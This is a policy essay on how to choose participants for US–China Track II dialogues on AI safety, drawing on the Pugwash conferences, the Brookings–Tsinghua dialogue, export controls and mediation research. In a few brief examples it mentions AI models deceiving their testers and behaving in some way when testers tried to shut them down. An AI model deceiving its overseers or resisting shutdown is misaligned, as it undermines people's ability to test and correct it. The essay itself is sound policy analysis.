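Much of this research doesn't apply to expert talks. Workshop guests can't offer money or troops or make threats, as a mediator in a civil war may, and they don't usually carry private messages between the parties. The biggest difference is that participants can check many technical claims for themselves. If a Singaporean researcher says that a model deceived its testers, a Chinese colleague can ask for the test and run it on another model, whatever either of them wants politically. Bias matters more for claims that nobody can check, such as those about a government's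 private intentions.

### Neutral countries have interests too

Neutral governments also want things from Washington and Beijing. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that American officials consider these countries more likely to let chips reach China. The officials will judge applications case by case, partly on how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

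Another part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

Governments and companies in these countries therefore have money at stake on both sides. Data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly rent computing power to Chinese customers, and Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. But the data centres need American permission for new chips. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that Singapore's ministries were already discussing the rule with American officials. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US authorities carry out checks in Singapore, according to Head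 Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

None of this disqualifies a Singaporean professor who studies how models fail. It matters more for officials and employees of data centre companies, especially if the agenda includes chips or the monitoring of computing power. Chinese participants may suspect such a guest of trying to please Washington, and Americans may suspect them of protecting Chinese customers. Thailand is on the list despite being a US treaty ally, so inviting someone from an allied country doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

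Singapore also has its own ambitions for AI governance. It wants to attract AI companies by being a trusted place to work, and it worries about relying on foreign systems that it can't fully inspect, as Teo, the minister for digital development, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026). In September 2026 it was the only Asian country to join the EU and 19 others in calling for international oversight of the most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Neither the United States nor China took part. Six days later its foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). This proposal is closer to the position of Beijing, which prefers to work through the UN, than to Washington's, although the Chinese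 government may dislike some of the safeguards. An American sceptic could therefore accept Singapore as the venue but see a Singaporean diplomat as an advocate rather than a neutral participant.

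## Drawing up the list: seats, roles and warning signs

A convener who has decided to include third countries still has to decide how many people to invite from each country and what they will do at the meeting. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), an essay from a research centre in Ottawa, argues that organizers often "trust their gut" about whom to involve and never explain how they expect the dialogue to change anything. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether the dialogue worked.

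Writing down the intended result before any names helps narrow the list. If the goal is that "within three months, testers in each country will have run the other's test for deception," the meeting needs people who run such tests and whose employers will let them share the method, plus a few who can explain the result to officials.

The next step is to agree on criteria. USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, one of the two handbooks that the guide by Guest and colleagues draws on, advises organizers to work these out with local partners so that all sides see the selection as fair. For a US–China dialogue, an American and a Chinese institution could agree on a rule such as "has tested or trained a large model in the past two years" before either proposes anyone, because it is much easier to argue about a rule than about a colleague.

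### An example with 24 seats

In an invented example, a meeting has room for 24 people. 90% of the American, Chinese and allied invitees have relevant technical experience, but only 50% of the neutral invitees do if the convener picks them mainly for their nationality.

| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| US allies | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| China | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Neutral countries | 0 | 6 | 4 |
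| **Bloc balance** | **+6** | **0** | **0** |
| Expected technical participants | 21.6 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| The same, if neutrals are chosen for expertise | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

For List B, the 18 Americans and Chinese supply 16.2 technical participants on average and the six neutrals supply three. Replacing six allies with six neutrals therefore removes the imbalance but leaves 2.4 fewer technical participants on average. The loss could be larger, because if each neutral has an even chance of being technical, there is about a one in three chance that no more than two of the six are.

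This loss comes from the selection rule, not from neutral countries themselves, so the convener can avoid it by holding neutral candidates to the same standard as everyone else. If 90% of them have technical experience, List B returns to 21.6.

The rule works only if there are enough qualified people to choose from. The earlier rough estimate was 40 suitable experts in neutral countries, about 13 of whom might be free and willing. List B would need nearly half of those 13, and List C fewer than a third. If the true total is 20, only six or seven would be available, and List B would need almost all of them. A convener who found four and filled the other two seats by nationality would end up with 20.8 technical participants. List C is the safer plan for anyone unsure how many neutral experts will accept.

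Inviting eight Americans, four allies and 12 Chinese would also reach zero, without any neutrals. This keeps the expected number at 21.6 and resembles what happened at IDAIS, where extra Chinese signatories did most of the balancing. But Chinese participants would then hold half the seats and Americans a third, which a critic in Washington would quickly point out.

These totals don't measure access to the two governments. List C has two fewer Americans than the others, and if only those two could get a meeting at the White House, the dialogue loses more than the table shows. Access also has a drawback, which an article in Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, calls the "Autonomy Dilemma". People close to officials can get a new idea heard but are less likely to have one than independent people, whom officials may neither know nor trust. The article doesn't fully resolve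 this, but it notes that organizers often invite retired senior officials, who know how government works and no longer have to defend its positions. Two or three such people in each large delegation would probably be enough for a technical dialogue.

The 90% figure is also generous because all technical experience counts equally toward it. Nine American model testers and nine Chinese computer vision professors would score the same as two groups of model testers, but they would have much less to discuss with each other.

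### Balance without changing the seats

How fair a meeting feels also depends on who runs it, who pays for it and whose language people speak. A convener who can't reach a balance of zero, or would lose valuable people by doing so, can adjust these factors instead. Nobody seems to have tested how much each one helps, and the suggestions below about joint chairs and presenters rest on reasoning alone.

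**Joint chairs.** If an American chairs alone, Chinese participants may suspect bias in who speaks next and how the discussion is summed up. Having an American and a Chinese co-chair deals with this, provided they also agree on the agenda and the summary. However, preparation takes longer, and either chair can block an item. The chairs may also start behaving like heads of delegation, which makes the meeting feel like a negotiation.

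A neutral host or facilitator also addresses the suspicion about who controls the dialogue, and can keep the discussion moving when joint chairs disagree. The Singapore exchanges drew many Chinese participants to a neutral host despite a very lopsided participant list. Finding a suitable person is hard, because few people from neutral countries know both how to run a difficult discussion and how AI models fail.

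**Allied experts as presenters.** A tester from the British institute could present her results, answer questions for an hour and leave before the group discusses its recommendations. If all six allies on List A did this, 18 people would remain, with a balance of zero, and everyone would still have heard the allied evidence. But presenters miss the meals and walks where participants get to know each other, and they aren't there if the discussion changes direction unexpectedly on the second day. A famous scientist may not want to cross the world just to present and leave. The convener should also find some Chinese presenters, or all the evidence will seem to come from one bloc.

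A dialogue that needs both wide representation and detailed technical work can form a **small technical group**. Eight people, say three Americans, three Chinese and two from neutral countries, could draft a testing procedure while the full group of 24 discusses how governments and companies might use it. The full group can then include people without technical expertise.

Guest and colleagues recommend working groups mainly for breaking a deadlock. People talk more easily in small groups, and the organizer can choose members who know the subject or get on well. Guest and colleagues borrow an example from Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar who runs Track II dialogues and wrote the other handbook they used. Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a broader group is stuck, because both sides know what it is like to serve on a submarine. People who test AI models by trying to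 make them misbehave may have a similar bond.

The other 16 may feel they are there to approve somebody else's text. Guest and colleagues think dialogues work best when participants feel they are "co-creating" the result, so the small group should bring back two or three options rather than a finished document.

Guest and colleagues suggest that each delegation include people with a range of views about the other country, because outsiders can easily dismiss an agreement among people who were already friendly. An American who supports strict chip controls and still signs a statement on testing is more persuasive in Washington than one who has always called for cooperation.

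USIP similarly says of peace talks that organizers can't change hardliners' attitudes by talking only to moderates. It also advises screening people before inviting them, because someone with no interest in the purpose of the meeting will probably disrupt it. Organizers could identify some of these people by phoning candidates to ask what they hope to get out of the meeting. Mixed delegations take longer to build trust and are more likely to argue about chips. Guest and colleagues note that mixed delegations also bring less benefit when participants' names are secret, since outsiders can't see the mix.

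**Both sides should find the funders acceptable.** Guest and colleagues recommend foundations with no strong link to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the countries taking part. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because of who paid for it. The *Canadian Government Executive* article adds that organizers should refuse money that comes with conditions and be completely open about its source. Refusing conditions can be awkward because, according to USIP, some funders design the whole process themselves and then look for someone to carry it out. Each side's institutions could pay for their own people's travel while a foundation that both accept pays for the venue. Raising money this way takes longer, and some willing donors will be unsuitable.

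**Interpreters who know the subject.** A convener who invites only fluent English speakers will miss some of China's best researchers. Interpreters make it possible to include them, but they need to know machine learning as well as both languages. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an interpreter who doesn't know the field may have to guess whether the speaker is worried about a model misbehaving or about somebody stealing it. Kimmel warns that even when both governments speak of safety, security or controllability, one may mean protecting users and the other protecting its own technology from foreign threats.

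Specialist interpreters are expensive. If they speak after each participant, the discussion takes nearly twice as long. Simultaneous interpreting avoids the delay but requires equipment and usually at least two interpreters working in shifts.

### Impartial but not neutral

Stanford University Press's *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, written for Jones's handbook, describes the facilitator's role as crucial to creating the right atmosphere and steering the process over time. According to Guest and colleagues' summary, Jones advises facilitators to be impartial but not neutral, meaning that they should treat participants fairly but may express strongly held views.

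*The ethics of neutrality in international mediation* (2025) says most people in the field understand neutrality as an absence of bias and an equal distance from the parties. Jones separates fairness towards people from having no opinions, which this definition does not. Suppose a participant claims that a model can't deceive its testers because it has had safety training. A strictly neutral facilitator would thank the speaker and move on. One who follows Jones's advice could say that published experiments contradict the claim and ask what the speaker thinks of them. She stays impartial as long as she would say the same to an American and a Chinese participant.

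The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just How Important Is Neutrality in Mediation* points out that a rule against strong views would exclude mediators whose knowledge of the subject could help. In AI safety, almost everybody who understands the technology has opinions about its dangers.

A facilitator can also help without taking a side. In one of Jones's dialogues, each group believed that its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each expected the other to act first. He pointed this out, and it broke the deadlock. American and Chinese participants could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that the other's government can simply order its companies to slow down.

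Jones later drew up a grid for facilitators to examine their own biases. Galipeau (2022) explains in *On the Ethics of Inclusion of Human Rights Abusers in Track Two*, a University of Ottawa research paper, that the grid separates impartiality between the sides from impartiality about what the sides do. Someone running an AI dialogue could be even-handed between the United States and China while openly disapproving of any company that releases a powerful model untested. Facilitators may change their position as events unfold, provided they are honest with everyone about it.

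This is harder than it sounds, because a standard applied equally to everyone can still affect one country more. At an event described in Duke University's *Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy*, Jones said that impartiality means very different things to human rights advocates and to people who work on resolving conflicts. For the advocates, it means applying the same norms to everyone. A facilitator who thinks nobody should release powerful models openly may feel impartial in this sense, but the rule would affect Chinese developers most, and Chinese participants would notice. The facilitator should state this view at the start and let somebody else lead the session on open models.

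Not all practitioners would go as far as Jones. USIP tells facilitators to show that they have no stake in the outcome and never to criticize or judge a participant. Facilitators can partly reconcile the two approaches by correcting a claim without criticizing the person who made it.

A bias towards reaching agreement is easier to miss. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association article, pushing for a settlement can favour one party when the other would be better off not settling. A facilitator who badly wants a joint statement may put unfair pressure on whichever delegation has more to lose by signing.

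This advice comes mostly from practitioners' experience and has had little testing. Gbodossou (2014), in *Third-Party Requirements in Track Two*, found that facilitators in African conflicts sometimes succeeded without meeting the standard criteria, which included expertise in resolving conflicts. These are a few cases from a student paper, and they concern wars, but they suggest that a convener shouldn't reject a good facilitator for lacking the usual credentials.

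### Confidentiality and published names

Companies may keep their researchers at home if they fear that trade secrets will leak. Guest and colleagues recommend clear rules against sharing specific insights that would help others build more capable AI, and choosing people who are likely to follow them. Under such rules, a participant might describe how a model behaved when testers tried to shut it down, but not the training method that made it better at long tasks. The convener should send the rules to employers with the invitation, so that their lawyers can object before travel is booked.

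Guest and colleagues also suggest leaving out researchers who are directly advancing the frontier, unless they seem particularly valuable to the dialogue. That would remove some of the participants with the most technical depth. This seems a lot to give up, because Guest and colleagues themselves think a dialogue adds little to the risk of spreading insights that advance the frontier. Researchers who want to share such insights can already publish them, and the rivalry between the two countries makes most people careful. A convener who is still worried could invite the company's testers and leave out the people who design its training runs.

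Most Track II meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This helps people speak freely, and it can keep a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who suggested it. The rule shouldn't stop participants from reporting back to the groups they come from. USIP advises organizers to give them a way to share progress with those groups and bring back reactions. The simplest method is a short summary without names, which everyone approves before leaving.

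The organizer must also decide whether to publish the guest list. Secrecy lowers the political risk for people who attend, while publicity gives them credit for working on safety and makes any statement more credible. Guest and colleagues are unsure which is better and propose a compromise, in which the organizer names only those who benefit from being named and says that the list is partial. They assume that both governments will know who attended anyway. Paul Berg, the main organizer of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could call it a secretive meeting of scientists.

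A published list that omits some participants can have a different bloc balance from the meeting itself. If three of the ten Chinese participants on List C ask to remain anonymous and everyone else agrees to be named, the published list will show a balance of plus three, although the meeting was exactly even. Since published lists probably arouse more suspicion than private workshops, the convener should recalculate the balance before releasing the names. Withholding a few American or allied names may be the easiest correction.

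### Turnover between meetings

If the dialogue meets regularly, the convener has to decide how many people to replace each time. New participants bring new contacts and sometimes expertise the group lacks. Returning participants already know the rules and have had time to build stronger relationships.

Replacing even a few participants sharply reduces the number of pairs who have met before. Nine Americans and nine Chinese make 81 pairs across the two countries. If each side replaces three people, only 36 of the pairs at the next meeting will have met there before, compared with 49 if each side replaces two. For a dialogue that depends on trust, replacing two of the nine on each side is probably about right, with more when the subject changes.

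Turnover should be roughly equal on both sides. If the Chinese group stays the same while the Americans are replaced whenever they change jobs, the Chinese participants will have to explain themselves again each time. Neutral seats need the most continuity because there are so few candidates. A convener who wanted four new neutral experts at every meeting would run out of the estimated 13 candidates at the fourth meeting.

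### Signs of a bad list

Some problems only show up once the invitations have gone out. The table lists five warning signs a convener can observe, with a more innocent explanation for each. The remedies are suggestions that nobody has tested as a set.

| What the convener sees | Other possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most refusals come from one side | Visas, travel rules or a clash of dates | Ask a few of those who declined what would change their minds, and let an institution in their country propose names |
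| One side sends juniors in place of the seniors invited | The juniors do the technical work | Agree on seniority in advance. If it is too late, turn the meeting into a working session on testing and postpone anything that needs authority |
| People read prepared positions aloud | Poor English, or an employer who insists on approved wording | Circulate the statements beforehand and spend the session on a scenario or a test result |
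| Only one side signs the statement | The other side's employers were slow to give permission | Don't present it as a joint text. Publish a short summary by both chairs, or have a joint committee write something narrower |
| Nobody follows up in one capital | Participants have less influence than they seemed to, or officials are dealing with a crisis | Ask participants whom they briefed, and give some seats at the next meeting to people with better access |

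Refusals are the most useful warning sign because they come early enough to change the list. The convener should record them by country, along with any reasons given. If three of 12 invited Americans decline but eight of 12 invited Chinese do, something about the meeting is probably putting the Chinese off. It may be the funder or the venue, so it is worth asking before replacing the guests from US allies.

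Sending less senior people isn't always a snub. USIP favours "mid-level leaders", who have political influence but take part unofficially. It cites a workshop for Israelis and Palestinians that met from 1990 to 1993. The organizer typically recruited members of parliament, editors and heads of think tanks, and many people credit the workshop's ideas and relationships with helping to make the 1993 Oslo Accord possible. But if only one side sends substitutes, the other side's senior people may feel that they have wasted a trip.

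A very senior guest can cause problems too. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander repeated a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi to the official talks. Cai is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, and they feared his presence would make a technical exchange political. An unofficial convener can usually prevent a mismatch in rank by telling each side whom the other has nominated.

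If participants keep reading out official positions after the format has changed, the list probably has too many people who are close to government. The *Canadian Government Executive* article describes this as a constant danger for Track II meetings that rely on well-connected people. Replacing two or three of these participants with independent researchers should help, though the dialogue would lose some access to government.

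A lack of follow-up is the hardest sign to interpret. Galipeau describes people who attended peace workshops to look cooperative, and "forum-shopping", in which they chose whichever meetings suited their own agenda. The main example is Burundi in the 1990s, where there were so many unofficial mediators that the parties could play them off against each other. Something similar could happen with the dozen Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Kimmel thinks both governments may sometimes have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or delaying binding rules. Conveners could make such tactics harder by telling each other who attends which meetings and what comes of them.

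Most cases are probably less cynical. A researcher may sincerely support a proposal but be unable to make her company adopt it. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so they don't take a company's later behaviour as a betrayal. Kimmel also wants governments to tell outside experts which gaps in their knowledge need filling. A convener could ask one official in Washington and one in Beijing for a question before the meeting, so that somebody in each capital is waiting for the answer.

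## Keeping a dialogue going when relations are poor

Governments often break off official talks when relations turn bad. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. Kimmel lists similar withdrawals after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Experts have often kept meeting during such periods, and one argument for inviting participants from third countries is that they make this easier.

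A rough check is to compare two long-running dialogues, the Pugwash conferences, which had participants from many countries, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, which has had participants from only two.

### Who came to Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The usual list of participants has seven from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Kraft and Sachse count four from the Soviet Union, perhaps because they include an aide who travelled with the scientists.

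If China and Poland are counted with the Soviet Union, the bloc balance on the usual participant list was plus 11. For its size, the meeting was about as lopsided as the first IDAIS dialogue in Oxford. The Soviet scientists came back anyway, and the conferences grew. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one, and 223 people from 47 countries came to the twentieth anniversary meeting in Munich.

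The Soviets had more say in running the conferences than in that first guest list. A Continuing Committee chose the venues, the programme and the guests. From 1958 it had nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1962 each of these countries gave up a seat, and the committee added one member from Western Europe, one from Eastern Europe and one from either India or Japan. Neutral countries therefore had at most a small share of control, even after dozens of their scientists had attended.

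### Could scientists set allegiance aside?

The founders of Pugwash thought scientists were unusually well suited to this kind of dialogue because they shared a technical language and training in weighing evidence, and many already knew each other from before the war. The founders also claimed that scientists could put national loyalty aside for the length of a discussion. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and Pugwash's first secretary general, said participants came "representing nobody but ourselves".

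The founders' claims were never quite true. Communist governments picked their participants, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Speakers took national positions at every conference, especially during a crisis. Kraft and Sachse call the claims myths and think the leaders mostly knew this, but they also think the myths were useful. Scientists who believed they belonged to one community had a reason to come back after an angry meeting.

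Several meetings were angry. At Baden, near Vienna, in 1959, Americans and Soviets blamed each other for the stalled test-ban negotiations. In September 1961, a few weeks after the East German government had put up the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, the conference still met in Stowe, Vermont, with Soviet scientists present.

Friendship and the habit of staying in touch probably did as much as any ideal of science to keep the dialogue going. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch were both close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior Soviet member of the committee. Committee members wrote and telephoned between conferences and talked privately at other scientific meetings, so people on each side could still write to each other when the two governments were barely speaking. At the conferences, they applied the Chatham House Rule and set aside small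 rooms for unplanned conversations.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) similarly argues that exchanges led by scientists can make AI a less political subject. It adds that some scientists bring their own political bias and that policymakers can use "independent" experts for their own ends. Both points apply to Pugwash. Many AI scientists also have a loyalty that most of the physicists lacked, because they work for competing companies.

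### Cyrus Eaton's money

Pugwash owed its name and first meeting to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist who had grown rich in American steel, coal and railways. Days after Russell's announcement, Eaton offered to pay for a conference if it took place at his lodge in the village of Pugwash. Russell's group first turned him down because of this condition (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*). They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, and they accepted Eaton's offer.

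Eaton was the only funder of the first two conferences, and his office did much of the work. At the second, his assistant Betty Royon and her colleagues processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes. The organizers soon had trouble replacing him. To send Americans to the third conference, in Austria, they raised only $24,000 from about a dozen donors, including $10,000 from Eaton. They ran the Baden conference without his money or staff, and Rotblat thought it went less well, probably for lack of organization. They returned to the lodge the next month.

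Eaton was also a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and liked reporters to know it. Newspapers wrote about the conferences as if they were his. In July 1960 he received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. That September he told a news agency that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department had refused to let Chinese physicists into the United States.

In a published letter, the three American members of the committee said that nobody had looked into holding that conference in the United States, and that the Soviets had offered Moscow because every earlier meeting had been in the West. If they were right, the visa refusal that Eaton described never happened. They also announced that Eaton would fund no more conferences and could attend only as a guest.

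Zaidi, in *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, judges Eaton more kindly than most historians do, arguing that he was committed to peace and wanted a broader range of intellectuals to take part. That may well be true, but the American scientists worried about his reputation in the United States. Even after the scientists broke with him, American funders who suspected left-wing sympathies preferred safer causes.

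### Attacks from both sides

In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile report on the conferences. Western organizers were by then careful even with the word "peace", which many Americans associated with Soviet propaganda. Guest and colleagues note that President Johnson's administration later kept its distance from the conferences because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. But officials in the administration were happy to hear from the small US–Soviet study group, whose American members were better connected.

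Officials in Beijing, by contrast, criticized the conferences as too American. They admired Eaton, a funder who had publicly attacked US policy towards China. The organizers had dropped him to protect their reputation in the United States, and this hurt their standing in China. Barrett (2020), in *Minding the Gap*, found that as late as 1962 Chinese officials were citing the break with him as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

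A convener today could face the same choice over a donor with strong views on chip controls. Avoiding such a donor at the start is much easier than dropping one after the third meeting, when each side will look for a motive behind the decision.

### The treaties

Historians often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. At its London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic earthquake detectors, known as "black boxes", to watch for underground tests, which they hoped would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and they left underground tests out of the treaty, so it didn't need the boxes.

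The claim about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is stronger, though still uncertain. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, two American physicists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, but the Soviets present were unconvinced. Premier Kosygin was still defending such systems when he met President Johnson in June 1967. In 1972 his government agreed to limit them. The scientists had made the argument repeatedly, from early on, but American officials were making it too. The United States had also begun to build its own defences by then, which gave the Soviet government a reason to want limits on both sides.

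Better evidence may never appear, because Pugwash's leaders preferred to discuss sensitive business in person or by telephone, and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. Kraft and Sachse suggest looking instead at how long the organization lasted, as a sign that people found it useful.

A dialogue's long life is good evidence that contact continued, which is the question here, but weak evidence of influence. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had once worked for Pugwash, argued in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987) that most international institutions work well for ten to fifteen years and then decline but linger on, and that Pugwash was already fading. Martin Kaplan, its secretary general at the time, replied in *Pugwash Is Alive and Well, Thank You* that its activity had increased over the previous seven or eight years. Both can be right, since an organization can hold more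 meetings while fewer people in government pay attention.

### Why China stayed away

China took part in Pugwash from the beginning, but its involvement was slight. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan went to the first conference in 1957, was the only Chinese participant at the second and fourth, and led a delegation to Moscow in 1960, after which China stayed away for 25 years.

In an earlier article, *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), Barrett shows that senior Communist Party officials helped to choose the participants and set their goals, which included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and showing that China and the Soviet Union were united. The second goal was fading by 1960 because the two countries were quarrelling. By then China had also begun work on its own bomb, and officials in Beijing had concluded that Soviet, American and British interests dominated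 the conferences. Those three countries did hold every seat on the Continuing Committee at the time.

The Pugwash conferences are the closest historical parallel to a US–China dialogue with guests from third countries, and the guests didn't help bring China back. Scientists from India and other non-aligned countries attended in growing numbers, but China still left its invitations unanswered. Chinese officials seem to have cared more about who ran the meetings. After China returned in 1985, Zhou joined the Pugwash Council, and Beijing hosted the annual conference in 1991.

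Ghana did come close to making a difference as a third country. In 1965 Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to hold a conference there because Ghana was then on excellent terms with China. He asked for help from Dorothy Hodgkin, the Oxford chemist and Nobel laureate, who had friends among Chinese scientists and whose husband worked for Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah. The committee chose Ethiopia instead, so Rich suggested a smaller meeting in Ghana built around Chinese scientists. Hodgkin put the idea to Nkrumah, who liked it, and to the Chinese ambassador, who didn't say no. Ghana's academy of sciences was willing to host it.

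The meeting never took place. A coup removed Nkrumah in February 1966, and the Cultural Revolution began in China a few months later. Still, Hodgkin got further than the formal invitations had. She then held no post in Pugwash, and the committee was willing to support private talks that didn't use its name. A convener whose invitations to Beijing go unanswered could try the same approach, through a scientist whom Chinese colleagues already trust and a host country on good terms with China.

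### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, with only the US and China taking part. The dialogue continued while the two governments closed each other's consulates in Houston and Chengdu, fought a tariff war, and clashed over the origins of the pandemic, Taiwan and a spy balloon.

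Its best-known participants are specialists in security and policy, not people who build AI models. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side in the early years, and Fu Ying led the Chinese side. More recently, its main public representatives have been Ryan Hass and David Edelman, who both worked in the Obama White House, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua.

The visible results are modest. In December 2020 Allen and Fu published a joint essay on limiting the dangers of AI in weapons, which included the idea that some targets should be off limits. In 2024 the two institutions released a list of AI terms that their experts had defined together. On the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the progress "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and others moved the discussion forward a long way.

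Edelman said on the same episode that the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both countries fear that AI could start a conflict by accident or help terrorists build a biological weapon, and neither can deal with these risks alone. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two countries also had a mutual interest in the climate talks that China suspended in 2022.

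Edelman's other explanation accounts for the difference better. Governments have "total deniability" over what happens in a Track II meeting, so they can use an idea or ignore it. Stopping a few professors from meeting sends the other government a much weaker message than suspending official talks, and it deprives Beijing of a source of information. The hosts are also established institutions with good contacts, which matters because officials in either capital could probably have ended the dialogue.

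Third countries aren't necessary to keep a dialogue going, since even one lasting two-country dialogue shows that it can be done without them. The digital economy dialogue, with eight rounds, is a second example. Including third countries might still improve the odds, since Soviet scientists kept attending the multinational Pugwash conferences in the mid-1960s when the two-country study group had stopped meeting.

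Both formats have mixed records. The two-country format lasted for Brookings and Tsinghua but broke down for a while in the 1960s, while the Soviets stayed in the multinational format after the Chinese left. The cases differ in too many other ways to tell which format is more durable. The easiest safeguard may be for both sides to agree in advance that, if a two-country meeting becomes impossible, the same people will attend a particular international conference and talk there.

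### Laws, visas and accusations

Most obstacles that stop experts from meeting have little to do with how many countries take part; the main exception is an American law.

Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, named after Congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA from using its funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies, unless a later law specifically allows it. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it first certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology. The same ban covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which works on AI.

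The format matters because the restriction applies to acting "bilaterally". In 2013 NASA staff turned away Chinese scientists who had applied to attend an astronomy conference at one of its centres in California. Wolf himself wrote that they had misread the law, which restricted bilateral activities with the Chinese government and its companies but didn't bar individual Chinese scientists from a multinational conference. NASA reversed the decision. An official from the White House science office would therefore find it legally easier to attend a meeting in Singapore with people from ten countries than one with only Chinese counterparts.

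Even for that office, the law's reach is disputed. In May 2011, weeks after Congress passed the first version, the office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. Congress's auditors found that this broke the law, while the Justice Department argued that Congress couldn't use a spending law to stop the president's diplomacy. The ban doesn't apply to universities or companies spending their own money, or to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department. A multinational format therefore gives legal protection to only a few potential guests.

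Meeting in a neutral country or including experts from one does not exempt a dialogue from export controls. Under American rules, telling a Chinese citizen about controlled technology can count as exporting it to China, even if the conversation takes place in Geneva with a Swiss colleague present. Published research is exempt, so the practical solution is to discuss only published or publishable work. China's counter-espionage law, which the government widened in 2023, gives Chinese participants a similar reason to be careful about documents and data.

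Visa problems depend more on the venue than on who is invited. A 2020 US proclamation blocks student and research visas for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that Washington associates with the Chinese military. It doesn't cover short business visits, but people with similar backgrounds may still face delays or hard questions. A two-country dialogue can avoid the problem as easily as a larger one by meeting in Singapore or Switzerland. Pugwash faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when NATO countries didn't recognize East Germany and made its scientists apply for travel papers at an Allied office in West Berlin, which often refused them. Those scientists could still travel to conferences in countries outside NATO.

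The Chinese government can also keep its own people at home. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and discouraging company executives from visiting US allies unless the trip was urgent. This advice favours a neutral venue, or one in China. It isn't a complete ban, since prominent Chinese academics signed the statement from the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026. Company researchers may find it harder to travel than academics do.

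The last obstacle is that participants may be accused of helping an adversary or conducting private foreign policy. In the United States, critics sometimes mention the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids unauthorized citizens from negotiating with foreign governments that are in a dispute with the United States. Nobody has ever been convicted under it, and academics are very unlikely to be convicted for discussing how to test AI models. A newspaper story or a letter from a member of Congress is more likely to cause damage.

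Including third countries should help a little to protect American participants from criticism, because an "international AI safety workshop" makes a less striking headline than "secret talks with China". But a critic who checks the names will find the Chinese officials or military-linked universities just as quickly in a list of 15 countries as in a list of two. Telling the relevant officials about the meeting in advance probably protects American participants better, because the participants can then say that their government knew.

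### What the unofficial talks contributed in 2024–2026

Official talks on AI risk lapsed after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, while unofficial ones continued. The count of twelve Track II dialogues, which Kimmel takes from Concordia AI, covers all Western countries, so some of the twelve may not be US–China dialogues. It also doesn't show how many other dialogues failed, or how many of the twelve included third countries. Brookings–Tsinghua, with two countries, and IDAIS, with several, both kept meeting while official talks were stalled, so this period gives no reason to prefer either format.

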